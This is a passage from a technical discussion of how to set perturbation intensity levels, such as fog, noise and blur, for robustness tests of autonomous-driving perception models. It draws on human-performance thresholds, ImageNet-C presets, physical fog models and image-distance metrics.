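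The model on the car also received only part of each image. The program first cut 204 rows of pixels from the top and 35 from the bottom, leaving a strip 264 pixels high. Anyone setting intensity levels for that car should inspect the strip rather than the full image, because a person can work out where the street goes from a row of houses that the model never receives.

### An invented example with fog

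Suppose three assessors inspect the same foggy scene, with fog strength running from 0 to 1. The strongest fog in which they can still read it is 0.62 for the first, 0.70 for the second and 0.78 for the third. These numbers are invented. Five uniform steps from zero give three different scales:

| Level | Strictest assessor | Middle assessor | Most lenient assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
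| 2 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.78 |

Level 5 on the strictest scale is almost the same as level 4 on the most lenient one. A driving system that fails whenever the fog is stronger than 0.65 would pass all five levels on the strictest scale but fail at level 5 on the other two.

"Agreement" could mean several things. If all three assessors must be able to read the image, the maximum is 0.62. If two out of three are enough, it is 0.70. If they discuss it until they settle on a number, it could be anything from 0.62 to 0.78, depending on who gives way. Leonhard and colleagues do not specify which rule they used or how far apart their assessors were, so a reader can't tell how much the maximum depended on the choice of assessors.

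Three people also give only a rough estimate of where other people would stop. The average in the example is 0.70 and the standard deviation is 0.08. If individual limits follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the average is

$$0.70 \pm 4.30 \times \frac{0.08}{\sqrt{3}} \approx 0.50 \text{ to } 0.90$$

The factor 4.30 is so large because three values say little about how much people in general vary.

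An overly lenient maximum can also distort comparisons between perturbations. Leonhard and colleagues ranked 49 perturbations by how much they degraded simulated driving, using all five levels of each. A search program then uses this ranking to look for combinations of road and perturbation that cause failures. If the assessors were lenient with fog and strict with noise, fog will look more harmful than noise, even for a system that handles both equally well up to the human limit.

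### A better inspection

A tester can fix most of these problems and still use only a few colleagues as assessors. The main change is to show them separate images at different strengths in random order, instead of turning the strength up step by step. Psychophysicists call this the method of constant stimuli. The numbers below are only suggestions.

1. **Find the rough range.** One person turns up the perturbation in the usual way and picks eight strengths, from easily readable to hopeless. This person does not take part as an assessor.
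2. **Collect unseen scenes.** Use 40 scenes that the assessors have never seen, including difficult ones, at the size and crop that the model receives.
3. **Show each scene once.** Each assessor sees five scenes at each strength. The strengths rotate between assessors, so that a scene one person sees in thin fog appears in thick fog for another.
4. **Ask for an action.** The assessor chooses from a fixed list, such as "brake", "steer left", "steer right" and "carry on", or answers "can't tell". The tester compares the choice with the right action for the clear image.
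5. **Apply the pass rule.** The maximum is the highest strength that meets the rule chosen in advance, provided that all weaker strengths meet it too.
6. **Measure agreement.** All assessors also judge the same 20 extra images, at strengths near the limit.

At ten seconds per image, this takes each assessor about ten minutes per perturbation. Finding enough scenes is harder, because one assessor would need 1,920 of them for 32 perturbations. Virtual KITTI, the rendered dataset in the 2025 study, has 21,260 frames, but they come from only five driving scenarios, and consecutive frames look almost the same. It is easier to recruit more assessors and give each only a few perturbations, because scenes that one assessor has already seen can be reused with another.

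The result will still be approximate. Three assessors give 15 answers at each strength, so a 90% rule requires at least 14 to be correct. If people's true success rate at some strength is exactly 90% and their answers are independent, that strength will pass only about 55% of the time.

For the 20 shared images, the simplest measure is how often two assessors agree on whether they can tell what to do. But some of that agreement would happen by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

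$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share expected by chance. Suppose two assessors agree on 16 of the 20 images, or 80%. If each answered "can tell" for half of the images, they would be expected to agree on 50% by chance, and kappa would be 0.60. If each answered "can tell" for 16 images, the agreement expected by chance would be 68%, and kappa would be 0.38. With three assessors, the tester can calculate kappa for each pair and report the average.

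The tester should publish the individual answers along with kappa. A reader who prefers a stricter pass rule can then recalculate the maximum without repeating the inspection.

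## Measuring the human limit by experiment

Three assessors in the inspection suggested above would give 15 answers at each strength. Hu and colleagues collected 5,000 answers on altered images for each perturbation, enough to plot how people's performance falls as the images get worse and to test where the fall begins.

### A common scale for visual change

The raw parameter is a poor horizontal axis for such a plot. A brightness change, for example, has opposite effects on dark and bright images, and the plot would average them. Some perturbations also have several parameters, and the effect of one can depend on the values of the others.

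Hu and colleagues instead score each altered image against its original. They call the score visual change, or Δv, and calculate it from two existing measures of image quality.

Visual Information Fidelity (VIF) estimates how much information a viewer could extract from the altered image, as a share of what the viewer could extract from the original. It relies on statistical models of natural scenes and of human vision, so nobody has to look at the images. VIF is 1 for an unchanged image and falls towards 0 as information disappears. It rises above 1 when the alteration improves the image. The Visual Signal-to-Noise Ratio (VSNR) is a check on whether people would notice the change at all, and is infinite if they would not. For an original x and an altered image x′:

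$$\Delta_v(x, x') = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \mathrm{VSNR}(x,x') = \infty \ \text{ or } \ \mathrm{VIF}(x,x') > 1 \\ 1 - \mathrm{VIF}(x,x') & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If a viewer could still extract 30% of the original information, Δv is 0.7. A dark image that becomes clearer when brightened scores 0, while a bright image that loses detail under the same setting gets a higher score.

On a poster about the method, Hu and colleagues show one photograph with three amounts of frost. They label a Δv of 0.005 as a minimal change, 0.71 as a reasonable one, and 0.96 as unrecognisable to humans.

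These scores are still only a formula's estimate of what people see. An earlier paper by Hu, Salay and colleagues, *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, used VSNR alone, without participants, to estimate how much Gaussian noise would stay invisible in one road photograph, and arrived at a variance of up to 0.067. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, as they usually do, that is a σ of about 0.26, the same as ImageNet-C's level 4. Images already look grainy at a σ of 0.08, so the estimate would be far too high. An image-quality metric can rank images, but finding the level at which people can no longer read them requires testing people.

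### A fifth of a second per picture

For each of the eight perturbations, Hu and colleagues randomly selected 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. They set the strength of each alteration by drawing a parameter value uniformly at random from the whole range, so the images ran from almost untouched to ruined.

Hu and colleagues recruited about 2,000 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds, then had to choose between "car" and "not car". Five people answered each batch of 20 images. The researchers discarded the answers of anyone who failed a qualification test or a sanity check. That left 8 × 1,000 × 5 = 40,000 answers on altered images, and they collected another 40,000 on the originals.

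The experiment had to include the original images because people make mistakes even on clear photographs when they see them for only a fifth of a second. The baseline accuracy, m₀, is how often people answered correctly on the originals. Without it, the method would count errors caused by the short viewing time as effects of the perturbation.

Consistency needs a different baseline. No participant saw two versions of the same photograph, so a "changed" answer means that one person's answer to the altered image differed from another person's answer to the original. Two people sometimes disagree even when the picture has hardly changed, so Hu and colleagues use the consistency on the 5% of altered images with the lowest Δv as their baseline, s₀.

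### From answers to a threshold

The analysis turns these answers into two limits on the Δv scale, t_c for accuracy and t_p for consistency:

1. Calculate Δv for every pair of images and sort the pairs into intervals of equal width between 0 and 1.
2. For each interval, calculate the share of correct answers, m_k, and the share that match the answers to the originals, s_k.
3. Fit a smoothing spline, a flexible curve that evens out random bumps and outliers.
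4. For each interval, run a one-sided binomial test. This gives the probability, p_k, of seeing so few correct answers if people's true accuracy were still m₀.
5. Find the lowest interval in which the drop is statistically significant. Its position gives t_c, and the same steps with s_k and s₀ give t_p.

As printed in the preprint, the last step instead selects the smallest Δv at which p_k is *at least* 0.05. In an ordinary significance test, a value of 0.05 or more means there is no significant drop, so this rule would normally select the first interval, where the images have barely changed. It could not have produced the published limits, most of which are above 0.7.

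Elsewhere in the paper, Hu and colleagues say they want to find the point at which human performance drops significantly. *Reliability Requirements*, a web page on applying the method to object detection, also describes testing whether performance is significantly lower on altered images than on originals. The condition should almost certainly be p_k < 0.05, and implementations of the method should use that.

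They should also decide which edge of the interval to report. The lower edge is safer because the upper edge, which the printed rule returns, would put the interval with the significant drop inside the human-tolerated range.

More fundamentally, the limit depends on the number of answers. Suppose people answer correctly for 95% of the original images. With 100 answers in an interval, the test detects a drop only if accuracy there is 90% or lower; with 1,000 answers, the threshold is about 94%. A larger study will therefore tend to report a lower limit even if its participants see equally well.

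The answers are also less independent than a binomial test assumes. If 5,000 answers were spread evenly over 40 intervals, each interval would have 125 answers from only 25 photographs. A few unusually hard photographs could produce a statistically significant drop by themselves.

A tester can avoid the first problem by deciding in advance how large a drop matters. For example, the range could end where the fitted curve has fallen five percentage points below the baseline. More answers would then make the limit more precise without lowering it.

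### The measured limits

Hu and colleagues repeated the experiment for four perturbations on CIFAR-10, a collection of pictures only 32 pixels wide and 32 high. Their table gives these limits:

| Perturbation | ImageNet t_c | ImageNet t_p | CIFAR-10 t_c | CIFAR-10 t_p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | – | – |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | – | – |
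| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| RGB | 0.82 | 0.67 | – | – |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 | – | – |

For brightness, the paper's text gives 0.8 and 0.86, while its table gives 0.87 for both. The table is the better source because the paper refers readers to it for the estimated values.

The limits in the first column range from 0.48 for colour jitter, which randomly changes an image's colours, to 0.98 for defocus blur, so Δv does not measure difficulty equally well for every perturbation. Hu and colleagues say people easily recognise the defocused car in one of the paper's examples, which has a Δv of 0.985, yet the frosted picture on their poster was unrecognisable at 0.96. This is probably because blur destroys fine detail, which VIF measures as lost information, but leaves the outline that people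 need to spot a car.

A single limit for all perturbations would therefore be a mistake. A limit of 0.8 would exclude blurred images that people can still classify and allow colour changes well beyond the measured range. Δv is more useful for ordering images altered by the same perturbation.

The limits also depend on the pictures. For frost, t_c falls from 0.84 on ImageNet to 0.61 on CIFAR-10, and for JPEG compression it falls from 0.94 to 0.60. CIFAR-10 pictures look blurry even unaltered, so people have less detail to work with. But the consistency limit for contrast rises from 0.28 to 0.86. Low resolution probably doesn't explain why people tolerate three times as much change, and this difference is a reason to distrust any single threshold without a margin of error.

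Hu and colleagues checked whether their results depended on the choice of ImageNet photographs by refitting the curves to two random subsets, each containing 60% of the images. For all eight perturbations, the confidence intervals of the new curves overlapped those of the full set. This is only mildly reassuring, because each subset was part of the full set it was compared with, and where a curve falls slowly, a slight change in its height can move the threshold a long way.

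They conclude that the limits can be reused for new images of the same kind, such as road scenes from the same region taken by cameras with the same resolution and image quality. So a driving tester can't apply the limits in the ImageNet column to images from a windscreen camera.

### Checking a model against the limit

Once t_c is known, the requirement is that a model be at least as accurate on images with Δv up to t_c as on the originals. Hu and colleagues work through this check for ResNet-50 and Gaussian noise, where t_c is 0.91.

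They drew 200 batches of 50 photographs, allowing the same photograph to come up more than once, and added random amounts of noise while keeping Δv within the limit. ResNet-50 was right about "car" or "not car" for 99.53% of the originals and 99.08% of the noisy images. The difference, Δm, is 0.0045, and its estimated standard deviation is 0.0061. To pass with 95% confidence, the model needs an upper bound on the loss of zero or less:

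$$\Delta m + 1.645\,\sigma_{\Delta m} = 0.0045 + 1.645 \times 0.0061 \approx 0.0145 > 0$$

ResNet-50 therefore fails. It also fails on consistency, where the bound is 0.0011 + 1.645 × 0.0045, or about 0.0085.

None of the 13 models that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. They find this unsurprising because nobody had trained the models on images that covered the human-tolerated range. But the pass rule must also be part of the explanation. With a standard deviation of 0.0061, a model that lost no accuracy would still have an upper bound of 0.010 and would fail. With that much uncertainty, ResNet-50 would have had to score a full percentage point higher on noisy images than on clean ones to pass. Its accuracy on clean images was already 99.53%, so even a perfect score on the noisy images would not have been enough.

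The range extends until the data prove that human performance drops, but a model passes only if the data prove that its performance does not drop within that range. Uncertainty in the human data therefore tends to widen the range, and uncertainty in the model's results makes the test harder to pass.

To show that a new treatment is no worse than an old one, medical researchers agree beforehand on how large a loss would be acceptable. A similar allowance would make the noise check more useful, since almost no model could pass without one. ResNet-50, at 0.0145, would pass with an allowance of two percentage points (0.02) but fail with an allowance of one (0.01).

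The loss of 0.45 points is also an average over all noise levels from faint to the limit. If a model handled mild noise perfectly and made most of its mistakes close to t_c, the average would understate the loss there. Testers should report the loss in the highest intervals separately.

### Fewer experiments for similar perturbations

Running this experiment for every perturbation in a library would be expensive. In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) looked for perturbations that could share one set of human results.

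Shen and colleagues recruited 7,718 participants and tested 14 perturbations. The pictures again appeared for 200 milliseconds, but participants chose among 16 categories, which makes lucky guesses much rarer than with two. They collected about 70,000 answers on altered images and 50,000 on originals. They also simplified the scale by dropping VSNR, so that Δv is 1 − VIF, or 0 if VIF is above 1.

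On the human curves, accuracy falls slowly at first, then much faster after a turning point. The Δv at which this happens depends on the kind of perturbation, and for uniform noise it is about 0.8. This is lower than the threshold of 0.91 that Hu and colleagues found for Gaussian noise in the car task. One would expect a lower value here because the question is harder, but a turning point on a curve is not quite the same as a statistical threshold.

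Shen and colleagues summarise each curve by the area under it instead of by a cut-off. If s_a(v) is the accuracy at visual change v, the score is

$$\hat{R}_a = \int_0^1 s_a(v)\,dv$$

This is the average accuracy when every degree of visual change counts equally. It is useful for comparing people with models, some of which do slightly better than people in parts of the range. It doesn't set a maximum perturbation strength, so a tester who wants a human limit has to apply a pass rule to the published curves.

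To see which perturbations affected people alike, Shen and colleagues checked whether the 83% confidence intervals around the curves overlapped. They found two groups:

- **Noise:** Gaussian, uniform, shot and impulse noise.
- **Blur:** Gaussian, defocus, glass and median blur, and a general blur filter.

Motion blur did not fit into the blur group. It had its own curve, as did brightness, frost, colour jitter and changes of hue and saturation. With one experiment per group, 7 experiments could replace the 14.

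A tester who reuses the Gaussian noise limit for shot noise must find the shot noise setting that gives the same Δv rather than copy the parameter value, because the curves match when plotted against Δv. Overlapping intervals are weak evidence that two curves are the same, since a small study has wide intervals that will overlap for almost any two perturbations.

Models may still react differently to perturbations in the same group. Between a Δv of 0.8 and 1, the models did better with uniform noise than with Gaussian noise, although people handled the two about equally. The tester can skip the second human experiment but has to test the model on both perturbations.

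Shen and colleagues also suggest a quick way to find similar perturbations before running a full experiment. Participants see altered images and say whether the same perturbation produced them. If they do no better than chance, the two perturbations probably belong in the same group. The test gave a statistically significant result in less than a minute for each pair in the study. They estimate that this approach takes 5 minutes instead of roughly 5.55 hours. It will miss perturbations that look different but impair people equally, but this only leads to an unnecessary experiment.

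Testing at evenly spaced parameter values can leave gaps in the curve. For shot and impulse noise, the amount of noise grows exponentially with the parameter, so even spacing produces few mild images. Shen and colleagues' shot noise test images covered only 59% of the Δv range. The gap was at the mild end, where people rarely fail, but a gap near the turning point would make the limit unreliable. Testers can generate a few hundred trial images, plot Δv against the parameter, and choose settings that fill the range evenly.

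### From naming objects to road scenes

Both experiments asked people to name what was in a picture. A car's perception system also has to locate objects, and *DecompoVision* (Hu, Marsso and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to cover this. It splits object detection into two tasks with separate time limits. Participants first mark where the objects are, then name the object in each marked area. For tasks that also require the exact outline, participants draw it in a third step.

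The split follows from the rule for combining probabilities. The chance of finding an object and naming it correctly is the chance of finding it multiplied by the chance of naming it correctly once found. Results from the first two steps can be used for both kinds of task, which can reduce experiment time by 33%.

*Reliability Requirements* sets the limit for the combined task at the smallest limit of any step. If people could find pedestrians up to a Δv of 0.8 but tell them from signposts only up to 0.7 (invented numbers), the limit for detecting pedestrians would be 0.7. The same rule would suit the driving tasks discussed earlier, with the hardest necessary task setting the limit.

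Even with this extension, a tester needs to adapt the viewing time and the question to the driving task before using the method for driving. The tester also needs to recheck the noise and blur groups, because two perturbations that affect object naming similarly may still affect driving differently, as cataracts and blur did at equal acuity.

Shen and colleagues restrict Δv to pixel-level changes, such as noise, blur and colour shifts, because VIF is unsuitable for geometric changes. For example, if a camera slips slightly in its mount, every pixel may change while the scene stays just as readable.

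Δv is also a single score for the whole image. A cyclist may fill one hundredth of the frame, so a smear that hides only the cyclist will barely raise the score. For tasks that depend on small objects, the tester should calculate Δv for the area around the object as well.

The experiment takes a manageable amount of participants' time. The figure of 5.55 hours covers 2,000 images with five answers each, or about two seconds per answer. If a question about whether to brake takes five seconds, including a one-second view, then testing 1,000 altered road scenes and their 1,000 originals, again with five answers each, would take about 14 hours per perturbation, or 440 hours for 32 perturbations. If every perturbation uses the same 1,000 scenes, participants need to judge the originals only once, and the total falls to about 230 hours.

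A small inspection runs short of scenes that its participants haven't already seen. An experiment with hundreds of participants avoids this problem because each person needs to see only a few dozen scenes.

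## Setting levels without a new human study

Most testers won't have 230 hours of participants' time for 32 perturbations. They can copy levels from a published benchmark, derive them from physical quantities such as visibility, calculate them from a measure of image distance, or let a program reject images that have lost their meaning. None of these methods measures what people can see, so testers have to justify the levels they choose in some other way.

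### Borrowed levels

ImageNet-C is the obvious place to borrow levels from. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 effects to ImageNet photographs, each at five preset strengths. They say the results range from "negligible to pulverizing", but they give no rule for choosing the values and don't tie level 5 to a human limit.

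They did know that the levels were not equally hard. AlexNet, an early image-recognition network that they used as a baseline, got 56.5% of images wrong on average over the five brightness levels and 92.3% over the five levels of impulse noise, which sets scattered pixels to extreme values. Their overall score allows for this by dividing each model's errors by AlexNet's. A tester who only records the level at which a driving system fails makes no such correction. If the system fails at noise level 3 but passes at brightness level 5, the difference may come more from how the two sets of levels were chosen than from the system.

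The values are also specific to a particular image size. In YAMLE, a machine-learning package with an adapted copy of the ImageNet-C code, level 5 Gaussian noise means σ = 0.38 for ordinary photographs but only 0.10 for images up to 32 pixels wide. The stronger settings apply to all images above 64 pixels, however large. Level 5 defocus blur spreads each point over a disc about 21 pixels across, which would be only a mild blur in a camera frame 1,920 pixels wide.

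Shen and colleagues measured how much of the Δv scale these presets reach. They divided the scale into 40 intervals and counted an interval as covered if it held at least 20 images. ImageNet-C covered 59% of the scale for brightness, 54% for defocus blur, 44% for Gaussian noise and frost, and 33% for motion blur and glass blur. When they instead drew parameter values at random from the whole range, they covered at least 87% of the scale for each of these effects.

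The gaps in ImageNet-C limit which errors a test can detect. For Gaussian noise, it has almost no images with a Δv below 0.5, so a test that uses it can't show whether a model's errors begin at 0.2 or at 0.5. For defocus blur, it has none below 0.2 or above 0.8. The measured human limit for recognising a car through defocus blur was 0.98, so a model could fail on every image between 0.8 and 0.98 and still pass all five levels.

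Hu and colleagues compared the benchmark's ranges with the ranges people tolerated. ImageNet-C's range was wider than people tolerated for brightness, but narrower for Gaussian noise, defocus blur and frost. With the smaller CIFAR-10 pictures, the benchmark's range was too wide for brightness and frost, and too narrow for contrast and JPEG compression. Some lists of levels therefore need extending, so a tester can't fix the mismatch by cutting one level from every list.

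Researchers edit the lists in ways that make the level numbers harder to compare. *ConwayNet* extends the noise lists to nine levels, and the ninth replaces 90% of the values in an image with black or white. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* takes its blur values from one earlier paper and its salt-and-pepper noise from another, and it halves the two stronger blur values.

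The presets are also public, so a driving model may have been trained on them. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on their effects, but *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* describes a network trained on noise with exactly the five σ values from ImageNet-C. A tester who borrows those values should find out whether the model's supplier also trained on them.

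Borrowed levels are defensible for comparing a model with published results or getting a rough first look at its weaknesses. They don't show that people could read every image in the test. If a human limit exists for similar images and the same task, the tester can calculate Δv for the borrowed images, drop those beyond the limit, and add stronger ones where the borrowed levels stop short of it.

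### Fog in metres and blur in millimetres

A physical scale lets the tester say "visibility of 150 metres" instead of "level 3". For fog, the standard formula is Koschmieder's law. Light from an object fades exponentially on its way to the camera, while the fog adds light of its own:

$$I = J\,e^{-\beta d} + A\,(1 - e^{-\beta d})$$

Here J is the brightness of a point on a clear day, d is its distance in metres, A is the brightness of the fog, and β is the fog's density, or more exactly the rate at which it removes light per metre. Meteorologists define visibility V as the distance at which 5% of the light in a beam remains, which gives the conversion:

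$$e^{-\beta V} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \beta = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{V} \approx \frac{3.0}{V}$$

A visibility of 150 metres therefore means β = 0.02. In that fog, a lorry 20 metres ahead keeps 67% of its contrast, and a pedestrian at 60 metres keeps 30%. The formula applies to light, but ordinary image files store brightness on a compressed scale, so the program should convert the pixel values to linear brightness before applying it and convert them back afterwards.

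The fog in ImageNet-C can't be converted to a visibility distance in metres. Going by YAMLE's code, the program adds a random cloud pattern of strength c to the whole picture, then scales the sum down to fit the original range. In a picture that contains some pure white, this reduces contrast to 1/(1 + c) of its original value. From level 1 to level 5, c is 1.5, 2, 2.5, 2.5 and 3, so the contrast falls to 40%, 33%, 29%, 29% and 25%. Levels 3 and 4 differ only in the texture of the cloud.

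This contrast loss is also the same at every distance. At level 5 the lorry and the pedestrian both keep 25% of their contrast. Real fog would reduce the lorry's contrast to 25% at a visibility of about 43 metres, and the pedestrian's at about 130 metres. No single visibility fits the image, so a tester can't say whether level 5 is within the conditions the car was designed for.

The proper formula requires the distance to everything in the image. A simulator can supply these distances. For real images, *Putting Image Manipulations in Context* (Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues, 2018) used stereo camera data to make haze and defocus more realistic, and tested systems that detect people. In some cases performance dropped catastrophically after a barely perceptible change, which is a reason to include very weak levels on any physical scale. The researchers could also sometimes predict how well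 a system would perform under the distance-based effects without distance data.

Defocus can also be measured physically, as the distance δ between the sensor and the plane where the lens focuses. A distant point then blurs into a disc of diameter δ/N, where N is the lens's f-number. In an invented example, a camera has an f/2 lens and pixels 3 micrometres wide. ImageNet-C's 21-pixel disc would be 63 micrometres across on this sensor, so the sensor would have to be 126 micrometres out of place, or about an eighth of a millimetre. The camera's maker can say whether heat or a knock could move it that far.

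Testers can set the highest weather level using records from the place where the vehicle will drive. Hu and colleagues note that heavy snow may matter less for cars in tropical regions, and Shen and colleagues suggest giving it more weight in arctic ones. A shuttle operator, for example, could look up the thickest fog the local weather station has recorded during service hours.

But a record of the conditions a car will meet doesn't show whether a person could drive in them, since fog sometimes gets too thick for anyone. Physical levels are easiest to defend when the maker has stated the car's operating conditions in the same units, for example "down to 100 metres of visibility". The tester then has a limit that doesn't depend on anyone's eyesight, and can test just above and just below it. Without such a statement, physical units still make the test easier to understand and reproduce, but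 someone has to choose the maximum level.

### Distances between images

A tester can also rate an altered image by its distance from the original, using a formula or a neural network. Δv is one such measure. *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric* (2020) uses another to put different effects on one scale. The method adds Gaussian noise to clean images at 40 strengths, from σ = 0.01 to 0.60, and calculates the average distance for each. It then matches each ImageNet-C effect, at each level, to the noise strength with the nearest average distance. As a check, the method matched ImageNet-C's own noise levels to the correct σ values.

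A tester could use this to derive a limit for fog from a human limit for noise without more participants, but I would not rely on the result. The measured human limits show that images with equal Δv can differ greatly in difficulty. A different metric might do better, but only human data could show that. The conversion is safer between effects that people find about equally hard at the same Δv, such as Gaussian and shot noise.

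Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Training Against Image Corruption for Learning-based Steering*, set levels for driving images with a measure that compares whole datasets. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) starts by running both sets of images through a trained recognition network, Inception V3, and recording the network's internal features. If the features have means μ₁ and μ₂ and covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂, then:

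$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

A set of blurred images that produces nearly the same features as the clean set has an FID near zero.

Their model predicts a steering angle from one image. They define its sensitivity as the change in its mean accuracy for each unit of change in FID, and they place levels more densely where sensitivity is high:

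1. They choose ten strengths of a perturbation by judgement.
2. They calculate the FID and the steering accuracy for each strength.
3. They keep the weakest and the strongest, and pick three in between so that the smallest gap between neighbouring levels, counting both accuracy and FID, is as large as possible.

This is a good use of five levels, and it made it possible to compare effects whose parameters have nothing in common. The steering model was most sensitive to changes in brightness and least sensitive to blur and noise.

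The method does not find the limit of what people can read, though, because they chose all ten levels by judgement, including the strongest. For noise, the strongest level is σ = 200 on the 0-to-255 scale, or 0.78 on the 0-to-1 scale, about twice as strong as level 5 in ImageNet-C. They remark that FID values below 50 are more common in the real world. That could serve as a rough cap, but it concerns realism rather than readability. FID also describes a whole set, so a set with an acceptable value can include images that nobody could read.

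The levels also depend on the model. After retraining, its accuracy will fall at different strengths, so the same procedure will pick different levels. That is no problem for Shen, Zheng and colleagues, who wanted efficient training data, but in a safety test, two versions of a car would face different tests under the same level numbers. A tester who uses FID should set the levels once, with a reference model, and use them for every version.

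### Automatic validity checks

Some perturbations have no strength parameter that a tester could limit. A diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise step by step, can turn a sunny street into a snowy one from a written description, but it may also bend the road or delete a cyclist. Instead of limiting strength, the tester can use a checker, a program that accepts or rejects each finished image.

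One checker design runs a pixel-labelling model on the original and altered images, and accepts the altered image if the areas labelled "road" have an IoU above some threshold. This detects a bend that has moved, but misses a deleted cyclist unless the checker also compares the areas labelled "cyclist".

A published validity rate may be the share of generated images that the checker accepted, like the 84% in Riccio and Tonella's study, or the share of accepted images that people confirmed as valid. The first can be high because the images are good or because the checker accepts too many invalid ones.

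Near the limit, more of the images a checker accepts will also be invalid, even if its error rates stay the same. Suppose, for illustration, that it accepts 95% of valid images and 20% of invalid ones. If 800 of 1,000 mildly altered images are valid, the checker accepts 760 valid images and 40 invalid ones, so 5% of the accepted images are invalid. If only 300 of 1,000 are valid at a stronger setting, it accepts 285 valid images and 140 invalid ones, so about a third are invalid.

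The opposite error, rejecting an image that people can read, is more worrying. If the checker is a neural network, snow that causes errors in the driving model may cause errors in the checker too. The checker will then reject a readable image on which the driving model fails, and that failure will never appear in the results. The tester can estimate how often this happens by having people look at a sample of rejected images, a step that is easy to forget because nobody intends to use those images.

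Automatic checks are therefore defensible for sorting large numbers of generated images, but only after people have reviewed a sample from both sides of the limit, including images close to it. This review takes much less work than a full human study.

### Spacing the levels below the maximum

Once the maximum is fixed, the range can be divided evenly, as PerturbationDrive does. Equal steps in a parameter rarely look equal to a viewer, though, and the resulting levels depend on which parameter the program uses.

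Fog shows this clearly. Suppose the maximum is a visibility of 60 metres, and the object that matters is a pedestrian 60 metres away, who has then lost 95% of their contrast. The tester could take five equal steps in the density β, five equal steps in visibility from 300 metres down to 60, or five equal steps in lost contrast. Each cell gives the visibility, followed by the contrast that the pedestrian has lost:

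| Level | Equal steps in β | Equal steps in visibility | Equal steps in lost contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 m (45%) | 300 m (45%) | 850 m (19%) |
| 2 | 150 m (70%) | 240 m (53%) | 380 m (38%) |
| 3 | 100 m (83%) | 180 m (63%) | 210 m (57%) |
| 4 | 75 m (91%) | 120 m (78%) | 130 m (76%) |
| 5 | 60 m (95%) | 60 m (95%) | 60 m (95%) |

With equal steps in β, the levels bunch at the strong end. The first step removes 45% of the contrast, and the last removes only 4%. A system that fails when visibility is below 200 metres would fail at four of the five levels in the first column, three in the second and two in the third, even though all three scales end at the same maximum.

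Levels can bunch at the weak end too. Shot noise imitates the random arrival of light at the sensor. *ConwayNet* replaces a pixel value x with k/c, where k is a random count with mean cx. The standard deviation is √(x/c), so a smaller c means stronger noise. Five evenly spaced values from c = 60 to c = 3 give a mid-grey pixel standard deviations of 0.09, 0.10, 0.13, 0.17 and 0.41. The first four levels look much alike, and then the noise more than doubles at the fifth. ImageNet-C avoids this by setting c to 60, 25, 12, 5 and 3, which gives 0.09, 0.14, 0.20, 0.32 and 0.41. Its Gaussian noise levels also rise by a nearly constant factor of about 1.5.

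Some published lists are less even. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* reports the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of pixel error in decibels, for each level of many effects. Lower values mean more distortion. For lens blur, the steps from one level to the next are 4.1, 2.7, 1.4 and 0.8 decibels, so levels 4 and 5 are nearly the same. For darkening, the steps are all close to 6 decibels. For one colour-saturation effect, the first step is almost 32 decibels and the other three are about 3 or less, so level 1 is close to the original and level 2 is much more distorted.

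A tester can space the levels by visual change without recruiting anyone:

1. Apply the perturbation to a few hundred images at about 20 strengths, up to the maximum.
2. Calculate the average Δv for each strength and fit a rising curve.
3. Divide the Δv axis into five equal steps, from zero to the value at the maximum.
4. Use the curve to convert each of the five values back into a strength.

Shen and colleagues suggest a similar conversion for covering the whole scale evenly with random samples, but warn that repeating it until coverage is good enough would take a lot of computing. Using five fixed levels takes far less. The tester should record how widely Δv varies between scenes at each level.

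Equal visual steps aren't always the best choice. For uniform noise, the turning point in human accuracy was at a Δv of about 0.8. If the maximum is 0.9, equal steps put the first four levels at 0.18, 0.36, 0.54 and 0.72, all before the turning point. This spacing suits a tester who wants to find where a system's errors begin. Adding a level or two between 0.72 and 0.9 would help a tester who mainly wants to know how the system performs on images that people find hard.

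## Effects on model-level scores and rankings

When a model only labels recorded images and doesn't control a vehicle, the choice of intensity range can almost entirely determine the result. The clearest figures come from the 2025 simulator study, in which Lambertenghi and colleagues tested SegFormer on Virtual KITTI. They trained the model on three of the dataset's driving scenarios and tested it on a fourth, in sunny weather, with five levels of each perturbation.

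Under Gaussian noise, SegFormer lost 3% of its clean IoU of 0.66 at the mildest level and 65% at the strongest. The table sets those scores beside the results for five other perturbations:

| Perturbation | Average of five levels | Best level | Worst level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| False colour | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| Fog | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Speckle noise | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
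| JPEG artefacts | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Brightness | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.65 |

The paper doesn't number the best and worst levels, but its text treats the lowest scores as those at the highest intensities.

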